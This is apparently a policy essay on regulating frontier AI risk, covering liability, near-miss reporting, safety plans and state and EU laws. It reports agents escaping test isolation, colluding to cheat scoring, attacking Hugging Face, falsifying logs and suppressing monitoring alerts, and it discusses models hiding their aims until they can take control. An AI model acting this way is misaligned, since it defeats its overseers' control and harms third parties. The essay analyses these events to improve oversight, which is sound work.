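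The payment formulas were simple. Under the output contract, for example, a provider earned 850 rupees for each percentage point by which the haemorrhage rate among its patients fell below 35%. Under the input contract, it earned 750 rupees for each percentage point by which its childbirth care exceeded 65% of what the guidelines recommended. The researchers interviewed 2,895 mothers shortly after birth instead of relying on providers' own records. They used questions that earlier research or their own observation of 150 deliveries had shown to be reliable. A provider that sent risky patients elsewhere to improve its figures would lose its contract, and a survey of nearby households found no sign that any provider had done this.

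| | Input contract | Output contract |
|---|---|---|
| Providers in the final sample (control group: 44) | 38 | 53 |
| Change in haemorrhage rate (control group: 36.5%) | Down 8.4 points, or 23% | Down 7.4 points, or 20% |
| Average payment | 13,850 rupees | 56,812 rupees |
| Haemorrhage rate of highly trained providers compared with others | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Advice to mothers on newborn care | No comparable fall | Fell |

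Haemorrhage fell by about 21% in both groups, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance. Neither contract significantly changed the other three outcomes, which providers had less power to influence. Providers in both groups were more likely to stock drugs that reduce bleeding. Yet the input group showed no improvement on the broad indices of recommended care, so overall compliance was a poor guide to the benefit, as in BetterBirth.

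The results for trained providers support Raith's and Prendergast's argument. Nearly 60% of the providers had advanced qualifications in obstetrics or a related field. Under the output contract, these providers were 36 percentage points more likely to report trying new strategies than those with only basic training, and their patients had fewer haemorrhages. Under the input contract, training made no significant difference to either. The researchers could not assign training at random, and highly trained providers worked in better-equipped clinics, but allowing for the equipment did not change the result. An AI developer is more like the highly trained providers than those with basic training, at least on technical questions.

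The output contract cost about four times as much as the input contract for the same fall in haemorrhage, though part of the gap may be compensation for risk. Mohanan and colleagues caution that their figures, which seem to favour inputs, do not show which type of contract is more efficient in general. They had to set the payment rates without knowing how hard each improvement would be, and they call the equal fall in haemorrhage a "convenient accident". They also tested only one set of rates, and a less generous output contract might have achieved the same result for less.

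Providers on output contracts also gave mothers less advice on caring for newborns, although newborn death was one of the outcomes that affected their pay. Before the experiment, about 35% had named it as the hardest of the four outcomes to improve, and many thought it depended on what families did at home. They seem to have focused on the outcomes they expected to be paid for improving. A developer liable for every kind of harm might likewise concentrate on the harms it thought it could prevent and neglect the others, even if it was wrong about which ones it could prevent.

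The experiment could test outcome-based pay because haemorrhage was common. At the control group's rate, about eight of the 21 or so mothers interviewed for each provider would have had one. An AI developer with a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe would take nearly 800 years, on average, to have eight. The experiment is good evidence that skilled people use their knowledge when someone pays them for frequent, measurable results, but it can't show that they would do so to avoid a penalty they will probably never face.

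### When a precise rule is worth writing

Whether a precise rule is worth its cost also depends on how often the conduct it governs recurs. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, for example by requiring 50 attempts to break out of a test environment. A standard, such as a duty to test "reasonably", gets much of its content afterwards, when a judge or official decides whether particular conduct met it. A rule costs more to write because someone has to do the research in advance. A standard costs more to use because everyone it covers, and every court that applies it, has to work out what it means, so a rule saves more when the conduct is frequent.

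Suppose that a testing rule costs $10 million to research and write. Under a vague standard, the developer and the regulator together spend $1 million per model release working out how much testing is reasonable. Under the rule, they spend $100,000. The rule saves $900,000 per release and pays for itself by the twelfth release. If the law covers 20 releases a year, that takes about seven months.

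Precise rules have to govern frequent conduct to be worth writing, but the harm they are meant to prevent can be rare. AI catastrophes may never happen, but developers train and release models all the time, and the same questions about testing and security come up each time. Precise rules suit those questions well. They would be a poor way to apportion blame after a catastrophe, because lawmakers would spend years writing a detailed code that might never be used.

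Standards have another weakness when harm is rare. If courts decide what "reasonable" testing means only after someone has been hurt, and nobody is hurt for 20 years, developers have to guess what it means for all that time. An official who reviewed each release could define it without waiting for an injury, but would have to do much of the work involved in writing a rule.

Rapid change weakens the case for rules. If the testing rule went out of date after six months, it would cover only ten releases and save $9 million, less than it cost to write. If the regulator kept an old rule in place, the rule would become less likely to require the right precaution. In the two-precaution example, suppose that with each new generation of models there is a 20% chance that the precaution that works stops working and the other one starts working. A regulator that was right 70% of the time when it wrote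 the rule would be right only 54% of the time three generations later, little better than chance, while the developer would still be paying $50 million per model to comply.

A regulator can reduce the work of specifying inputs by making the rule less specific. A rule requiring developers to be able to halt any model within a minute will probably outlast one that names the software they must use. But inspectors then have to judge whether each developer's method works.

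### Making the developer write the plan

Management-based regulation is a compromise in which the regulator requires each company to study its own risks, write a plan for reducing them and, usually, follow the plan. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) contrasts it with rules that prescribe a technology and rules that set a required result. The company supplies the knowledge that the regulator lacks, and the regulator can enforce the plan before anyone is hurt.

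They argue that this approach is most useful when the companies are too varied, or their technology too changeable, for one set of precautions to suit them all, and when the regulator has difficulty measuring the results it cares about. Chemical safety meets both conditions. After an accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators wanted to prevent similar disasters at home, but serious accidents were rare and the plants had little in common. The federal rule of 1992 on handling dangerous chemicals requires more than 25,000 facilities to analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures, train their workers and audit their own compliance every three years.

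Coglianese and Crum argued for regulating AI this way in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They compare prescriptive rules to guardrails, which work only if someone knows where the road goes. They give the example of a ban on using race as a variable in AI systems, which could go wrong because a model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes and the ban could prevent the developer from finding out. They would instead require companies to document what their systems are for, identify possible failures, test for them and monitor the systems after release, perhaps with outside auditors. They accept that a regulator can add precise rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis line to a user who asks about self-harm.

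Their argument relies heavily on the variety of AI, from cancer screening to driverless cars. It needs some adjustment for the most advanced models, because few companies build them, using broadly similar methods. For these companies, the stronger reason to avoid fixed rules is that the technology changes quickly, which Coglianese and Lazer also count as a kind of variety. Catastrophic harm clearly meets the condition that results be hard to measure.

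There is some evidence that mandatory planning works. Coglianese and Crum cite 2007 research by Bennear that found reductions in toxic air pollution in American states that had adopted pollution-prevention planning laws. They also cite a 2017 study that found fewer foodborne illnesses after mandatory food-safety plans were introduced. Pollution and food poisoning are common, so neither finding shows whether planning reduces the risk of rare disasters.

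### Plans that are easy to keep

One objection is that a company will write a plan it can easily meet. Coglianese and Lazer expect that, without effective review, companies will write plans that minimize their own costs. This is less of a problem when a company's interests are closer to the public's.

Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Using fewer chemicals can save money, and some companies hadn't done it because they had never looked for ways to. Requiring only a plan won't be enough when a precaution costs an AI developer $50 million and mostly benefits other people. The regulator then has to make the developer both write a plan and follow it, as some recent AI statutes do by holding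 developers to their own safety frameworks.

Requiring companies to fix the dangers they find can discourage them from looking. Suppose a company thinks a study of its operations has a 10% chance of revealing a way to save $1 million and a 10% chance of revealing a danger that the regulator would make it spend $2 million to fix. On average, the company would lose $100,000 plus the cost of the study, so it would rather not do the study. If the law requires the study, the company can do it badly. An AI developer, for example, might test a model only for dangers the developer already knows how to fix.

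Food safety shows how hard this is for inspectors to catch. American seafood processors must identify the points at which food could become contaminated and set limits for each. Coglianese and Lazer report that inspectors visited once a year and looked at the plan for one product line, which was not running in about half the cases. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it. Meat plants always had inspectors on site, but many of them lacked the expertise to judge whether a plan was any good, so they could check only that the plant was following it. Officials at two large inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

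An AI regulator would oversee only a few companies, so it could review every plan before it took effect, as Canada does for fish processors, and hire people able to tell a serious plan from an undemanding one. Pay would be a problem, since those people could earn more at the companies they were reviewing. Private auditors could help, but an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

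The regulator could also compare the plans. If one developer promises to halt a runaway model within a minute and another allows itself a day, the regulator can ask the slower company to explain the difference. This gives the regulator knowledge that no single company would volunteer. But if the regulator then makes everyone meet the most ambitious promise, developers will learn to promise less. To prevent this, it needs to reward the company that made the promise, for instance with fewer inspections or faster approval.

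## Using near misses and test results as evidence

An inspector can confirm that a developer is following its safety plan without learning whether the plan still works on the latest model. Near misses, which are events that could have led to serious harm but did not, can help show whether it does. For example, a single escape from a test environment that should be escape-proof shows that it isn't, even if the developer's paperwork is in order.

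Near misses can also supply some of the information that catastrophes are too rare to provide. Suppose near misses in the running example are a hundred times as common as catastrophes, and care reduces both in the same proportion. A careless developer then averages one near miss a year, and a careful one averages one every ten years. For a careful developer, a year's count of near misses contains roughly 0.1 units of Fisher information about care, a hundred times as much as the year's record of catastrophes.

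If near misses occur independently, a careful developer has about a 90% chance of a year without one, and a careless developer has about a 37% chance. Each year without a near miss therefore multiplies the odds that the developer is careful by about 2.5. A regulator that started at even odds would reach 20 to 1 after three years and four months without a near miss. Reaching the same odds by counting years without a catastrophe would take 331 years.

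The penalty for a near miss can also be much smaller than the $11.1 billion needed for a catastrophe. Each year, care costs this developer $100 million and prevents an average of 0.9 near misses, so a penalty of about $111 million per near miss would make care worthwhile. Even a start-up with $500 million could pay the penalty for one near miss.

Using near misses as evidence assumes that they have the same causes as the catastrophe, so that the same precautions prevent both, and that someone reports every near miss.

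### Injuries at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, contract workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating an excellent record on personal injuries. Shortly afterwards, an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

After the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), often called the Baker Panel. The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and other faults that can lead to fires and explosions. Before the explosion, BP had relied mainly on injury rates to measure process safety at its American refineries. BP wrongly took improving rates as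 a sign that process safety was acceptable, although a company can reduce falls and vehicle crashes without inspecting its pipes.

Better evidence was available from earlier near misses, which were much more closely related to the explosion than the injuries were. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* notes that the unit that exploded had a long history of releases, fires and other incidents, yet BP had put trailers as close as 121 feet away. The Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) covers previous incidents involving the same venting system, problems starting up the same tower, and a 2002 study that warned of a major accident. According to the Baker Panel, BP tracked some relevant measures but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. BP also combined data from different refineries as reports moved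 up the company, so senior managers no longer saw separate figures for each refinery.

Combining unlike incidents can destroy nearly all the information in them. Suppose the careful developer also has nine minor incidents a year that are unrelated to catastrophe and would be just as frequent if it were careless. If the regulator sees only the total, random variation in the minor incidents hides the change in the important ones. The information in a year's count falls from 0.1 units to about 0.001, which is no more than the record of catastrophes provides.

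For an AI developer, minor incidents might be agents accidentally deleting a user's file, and important ones might be agents evading monitoring. A regulator can separate the two by requiring the developer to record the cause of each incident and counting the important ones separately. But to decide which incidents are important, the regulator needs a theory of how a catastrophe would happen, and that theory may be wrong. It can check whether a near miss is relevant by asking if the precaution that would have prevented it would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

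BP made this mistake at more than one site. Insurance Journal reports that on the day the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, company executives had flown out partly to praise its crew for having no injuries that led to missed work.

### When fewer reports mean less reporting

A regulator sees only the incidents that someone detects and reports. If a developer reports half as many as last year, it may have become more careful, or it may be reporting a smaller share of its incidents.

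| | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Second year, with more care | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Second year, with less reporting | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Second year, with more care and more reporting | 70 | 90% | 63 |

A regulator that judged the developer by its reports could not tell the second row from the third. It would also think the developer in the last row had become slightly worse, even though that developer had prevented 30 incidents and was reporting the rest more honestly.

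The problem is worse if careless developers are also the least likely to report near misses. If a careful developer averages one near miss every ten years and reports them all, and a careless one averages one a year but reports only one in ten, both average one report every ten years. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for any number of reports, so the count contains no information about care.

If engineers expect to be fined or lose a bonus each time they report an incident, they have a reason to describe an escape as a software fault. The Baker Panel thought BP's own system probably led to underreporting of incidents and near misses, so even a company's managers may not have a reliable count.

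Some AI incidents may also become harder to detect. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's chain of thought can reveal about potential misbehaviour. If a developer relied on this monitoring, its incident count could fall when it switched to a new model, even if the new model misbehaved just as often. Boone reports that, according to California's lawsuit, OpenAI has also found that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

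### Making concealment more expensive

The law can counter the incentive to hide incidents by penalizing concealment more than occurrence. Let *F* be the penalty for an incident that the developer reports, *G* the total penalty for one that it hides and the regulator later discovers, and *q* the chance of discovery. A developer interested only in money reports the incident if

F < q · G

If the regulator discovers one hidden incident in five, the penalty for hiding an incident must be more than five times the penalty for reporting it. In the running example, the penalty for a reported near miss is $111 million, so the penalty for a hidden one must be more than $555 million. A start-up with $500 million cannot pay that. Its expected loss from hiding a near miss is at most $100 million, which is less than the penalty for reporting, so it would hide the near miss. It would also skip the precautions,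 since preventing 0.9 near misses a year would save it only $90 million in expected penalties.

Raising the chance of discovery is a less costly way to deter hiding incidents than raising the penalty. If the regulator discovered half of all hidden incidents, any penalty above $222 million would be enough. Tamper-proof logs, protection for whistleblowers and unannounced inspections all make discovery more likely. Outsiders can also look for incidents, for example in the chatbot transcripts that users post online, although the number they find there depends on how many people post.

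The regulator could instead charge nothing for an incident that the developer reports promptly, so that even a small penalty for concealment would be enough to encourage reporting. The developer would lose the direct incentive to prevent near misses, but the regulator would get better information and could use it to decide where to inspect. A careless developer might still hide incidents to avoid the inspection.

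A penalty for concealing incidents does not apply to those the developer never notices, and it may encourage the developer to monitor less. A regulator therefore needs to require monitoring as an input and test how well it works. Suppose inspectors stage 20 harmless incidents and the developer reports 12 of them. If it detects and reports real incidents at the same rate, 30 reports of real incidents imply that about 50 occurred. Staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the true number would be higher.

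Companies also need to learn why an incident happened. According to The Decoder, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has asked developers to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. Once a company knows the cause of an incident, repeated incidents with the same cause are stronger evidence of carelessness than a single one, because the company has had a chance to fix the problem.

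### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and looked for ways to cheat on the test. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

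The direct harm was limited. Xinhua reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Yet the attack revealed a good deal about OpenAI's precautions, much of which appears in the company's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Precaution | What happened |
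|---|---|
| Isolation | Agents reached the internet without permission in May, and again in July after OpenAI had repaired the affected system |
| Passing on warnings | A team saw agents exchanging messages and getting online in late May, but the leaders handling a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was |
| Incident response | The repair happened to erase the agents' messages, and OpenAI resumed testing without understanding the wider problem |
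| Monitoring | The alert that led OpenAI to discover the agents' activity came on 19 July, about a week after most of the attack |

In June, an inspector with a checklist could have confirmed that OpenAI isolated its test agents, monitored them and had a security team. The attack showed that these precautions did not work well enough, and it would have shown this just as well if the agents had accessed no customer data.

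The delay in understanding the problem is stronger evidence of carelessness than the escape itself. A careful developer might have an escape through a flaw nobody knew about, especially when its models are good at finding such flaws, but it would be much less likely to see signs of the problem in late May and still not understand them in July. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and devoting more computing power to monitoring.

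METR's investigation provides good evidence about what the agents did, but it was not designed to establish whether OpenAI had been careful. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. Their remit excluded earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's investigation process. To analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, they had to rely heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, although only on a small scale. A developer therefore needs to keep its incident logs where its agents can't alter them.

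Independent investigators also have to consider how their work affects future disclosure. METR acknowledges that it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A regulator with the power to demand access would have less need to worry about losing future invitations.

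### More than 80 incidents, 27 disclosures

In its lawsuit, California uses the attack as evidence that OpenAI was careless. The Attorney General alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous, deliberately removed safeguards while experimenting with them, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, failed to follow its own policies, and misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

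The complaint and OpenAI's August account differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it first heard from Hugging Face. In the August account, OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert, it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and it then notified Hugging Face. In both versions, OpenAI found out only after the attack.

The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant per violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000. The state may be able to count violations differently, for example by the number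 of misleading statements. Even so, a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out. It also says that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and will keep working with the Attorney General's office, Boone reports. The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

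The gap between the 80 or more incidents in the filing and the 27 that OpenAI had made public also distorts comparisons between companies. Anyone using public figures to compare OpenAI with a rival would have counted about a third of OpenAI's incidents, without knowing what share the rival had disclosed. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial or hard to classify, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI was hiding serious ones. But outsiders can't check, and the state says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

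Companies also had no agreed standard for what to disclose. In September, researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to others it had already shared, and that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. Later that month, OpenAI published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. Tyler Johnston, founder of an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure has limits and that expanding the law would be a more durable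 solution.

The lawsuit may affect what companies disclose. The figure that OpenAI gave investigators now appears near the start of the complaint against it, and other developers may conclude that keeping a careful count is dangerous. California could reduce this effect by focusing its penalties on misleading statements and withheld records, although its complaint also covers the incidents that OpenAI acknowledged.

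### Punitive damages for smaller harms

Hugging Face's losses were small compared with what hundreds of agents might do to a hospital network or a power grid. If OpenAI had to pay only for those losses, the payment would not reflect the larger danger that the attack revealed. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes correcting this with punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's losses. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate, so developers have to pay for the risk before one happens.

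Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm could be so large that no court could collect the damages. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he proposes that courts or legislatures apply punitive damages when a system causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. He calls these "near-miss" cases, although someone was actually harmed.

In the running example, if there is one catastrophe for every hundred near misses and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, each near miss corresponds to $10 billion of expected harm. Adding that amount to the damages in each near-miss case would, on average, make the developer pay for the whole risk without anyone having to collect $1 trillion. But if the true ratio were one in 10,000, the right amount would be $100 million. A court would have to choose between such figures with very little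 evidence about the ratio.

The proposal has an advantage over penalties for near misses with no victim, because a victim can report the harm even if the developer doesn't. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed its involvement. However, a developer facing $10 billion in punitive damages would be willing to pay far more than the victim's losses to settle quietly. The law would need to require developers to report such cases even when they settle.

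Developers might also prevent the smaller harms without reducing the larger risk. For example, a company could train its agents never to attack well-known technology firms while leaving its test environments just as easy to escape. Weil proposes allowing punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. Courts would then have to assess the shared-causes assumption case by case. Under this rule, the attack on Hugging Face would be a much better basis for punitive damages than a chatbot's bad medical advice, because better containment could prevent both the attack and a far worse one.

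Some catastrophes may give no warning. A model that hid its aims until it could take control might never cause a smaller harm first, and a developer that expected this would expect no penalty under Weil's rule. Weil acknowledges in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. For these risks, a regulator has to rely on input duties and tests.

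American law would have to change before courts could apply the proposal widely. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that current law requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. It recommends strict liability and more flexible punitive damages, but concedes that these recommendations are much more controversial than its description of current law.

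### Certifying a failure rate

A regulator can also act before any near miss happens, by setting a maximum failure rate and requiring the developer to show before release that its system fails less often. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying AI systems this way. They criticize current AI standards for being almost entirely about process, and for accepting appointed officers, procedural safeguards and oversight logs, which can be complete even if a system is dangerous, in place of evidence about how often it fails.

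Under Levy and Perl's two-stage scheme, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and defines the conditions under which the system must meet it. They insist that this is a decision about values, which engineers should not make alone. The developer then runs statistical tests that don't require access to the model's internals. The system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ. Anyone can confirm or refute the result by repeating the test under the same conditions.

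The tests use two existing tools. The first, RoMA, takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy it records how confident the model is in its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or do so after a standard transformation, RoMA can estimate how often a wrong answer would win even if none did in the sample. The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many randomly chosen inputs and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, which says that for *n* independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the observed average by *t* or more is at most

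exp(−2nt²)

For 99% confidence, the developer needs *n* = ln(100)/(2*t*²), or about 2.3/*t*². In the best case, the observed failure rate is zero, so *t* can be as large as δ. The table compares this with the exact calculation for pass-or-fail tests in which the system never fails.

| Acceptable failure rate | Samples needed with Hoeffding's inequality | Tests needed with the exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
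| 1 in 100 | 23,000 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.3 trillion | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.3 billion billion | 4.6 billion |

At a million samples a second, collecting the largest number of samples in the table would take about 73,000 years, while collecting the number required by the exact calculation for the same failure rate would take 77 minutes. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative and could prevent developers from certifying systems that are safe enough. Yet their main example, an automatic braking system for cars, uses aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours. Failures per hour also need to be distinguished from failures per picture, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second gives the system 108,000 chances to fail every hour.

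RoMA's accuracy is another obstacle at such low rates. In one comparison, RoMA estimated that a language model would answer consistently 94.44% of the time when its inputs contained random typing errors, and an exhaustive calculation gave 94.61%. The two figures are close, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a failure rate of one in a billion. RoMA's formal guarantee also requires the model's scores to pass a test for a normal distribution, which language models' scores often fail when the inputs contain typing errors.

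The approach is much more practical for failures that are common and easy to define. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time after minor changes in wording. A regulator that wanted this rate below 1% could require 459 randomly chosen tests without a failure. Passing them would be far better evidence than a policy stating that the model refuses such requests.

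The bound holds only for conditions like those the tester sampled, because a random sample gives no information about cases that could not have been in it. Suppose a system has a certified failure rate of one in a million, but one real input in a thousand is of a kind the tester left out. If the system fails on all of those inputs, its overall failure rate is about one in a thousand, even though the certificate was correct for the conditions tested.

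This limitation is especially serious when the failure could come from an AI agent or a person trying to misuse a model, because neither acts at random. A determined attacker may find in an afternoon a weakness that random variation would expose once in a billion tries. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from the scheme because RoMA treats failures as random accidents. A regulator would learn more about containment from a team that searches for a way out than from a large random sample.

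Near misses can help a regulator choose better test conditions. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, hundreds of agents worked together, which a certificate based on tests of one agent at a time would not have covered. The regulator could respond by requiring developers to test containment with many agents running at once, and to repeat the test whenever they substantially change the model.

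## What frontier AI laws require developers to do

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, which are the most advanced AI models. The European Union's AI Act also regulates these models. A developer can break any of these laws without harming anyone, and none of them requires it to compensate victims, so they consist almost entirely of input duties. Most of these duties are a form of management-based regulation, in which the developer writes its own safety plan and must then follow it.

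Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* explains that the three state laws share a template. Their main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that involves the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

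### Writing the plan and keeping to it

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its central provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside experts, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company.

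The law lists the topics a developer's framework must cover but leaves nearly all the specifics to the developer. For instance, it doesn't define a dangerous level of hacking ability or state how much time outside experts should get to test a model. A developer would cover the topic of outside testing whether it committed to two days or two months.

The duties the law spells out are mostly about disclosure. For each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable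 and made in good faith. Officials can easily check whether a developer has published a report, but it is harder for them to check whether the report is true.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. This turns a company's promise in the framework into an input duty. If OpenAI had put its 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research in a framework under SB 53, the Attorney General could have sued the company for falling short of it, but would first have had to establish what the ambiguous pledge meant.

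The developer can also rewrite the framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore drop a promise it finds too expensive, as long as it publicly explains why.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as trusting developers to design their safety practices while government bodies verify what they say. They argue that much depends on how California implements the law, including how detailed it decides frameworks should be. They also think the state needs a stronger system for evaluating AI.

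### How the four laws compare

New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), closely follows California's law but requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules under the law. The office could demand fuller frameworks this way, but the extra requirements mentioned in the law concern reporting and publication, not how to test or contain a model.

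The EU's AI Act requires more of the precautions directly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate its systemic risks, protect it from intruders, and report serious incidents. The state laws require a developer to describe its approach to mitigation and follow it, while the AI Act requires it to mitigate a risk even if its own plan doesn't mention that risk.

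The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models explains how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Signatories write a safety framework, consider four specified kinds of risk, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable. They normally have to use independent outside evaluators, but each company proposes its own definition of acceptable risk.

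| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement powers August 2026 |
| Inputs fixed by law | Framework on ten topics, model reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports | Same, with a more detailed framework and a filed disclosure statement | Close to New York's, plus an annual audit | Testing, risk mitigation, security, incident reports |
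| Left to the developer | Danger thresholds, tests, safeguards, security methods | Same | Same | Most methods and the level of acceptable risk, subject to the Code or an adequate alternative |
| Breach without harm | Breaking the framework, missing or false documents, unreported incidents | Same | Same, or having no audit | Failing any duty in the Act, or refusing information or access to a model |
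| Who verifies | State officials; no compulsory audit | State officials; no compulsory audit | An auditor the developer hires, and state officials | The European Commission, through its AI Office, which can test models itself |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

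The state penalties are small compared with the $100 million annual cost of care in the running example. In New York or Illinois, a developer would pay that much only if a court found 34 violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each. The penalty clauses don't specify whether breaking the same promise every day for a year counts as one violation or 365. New York's original act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendment cut both figures by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

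The maximum EU fine rises with a company's turnover. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, enough to make a $100 million precaution worthwhile if detection were reasonably likely. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that a bill two US senators introduced in September would impose fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million. A company that broke its own published safety rules might also lose customers, so these figures probably understate the deterrent.

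### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing disclosure statements and protecting whistleblowers. From 1 January 2028, they must also have a framework and hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The act is the first American law to require such audits.

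The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the findings and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier AI safety and can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can protect its secrets by making the auditor read these materials on site and by restricting note-taking and copying.

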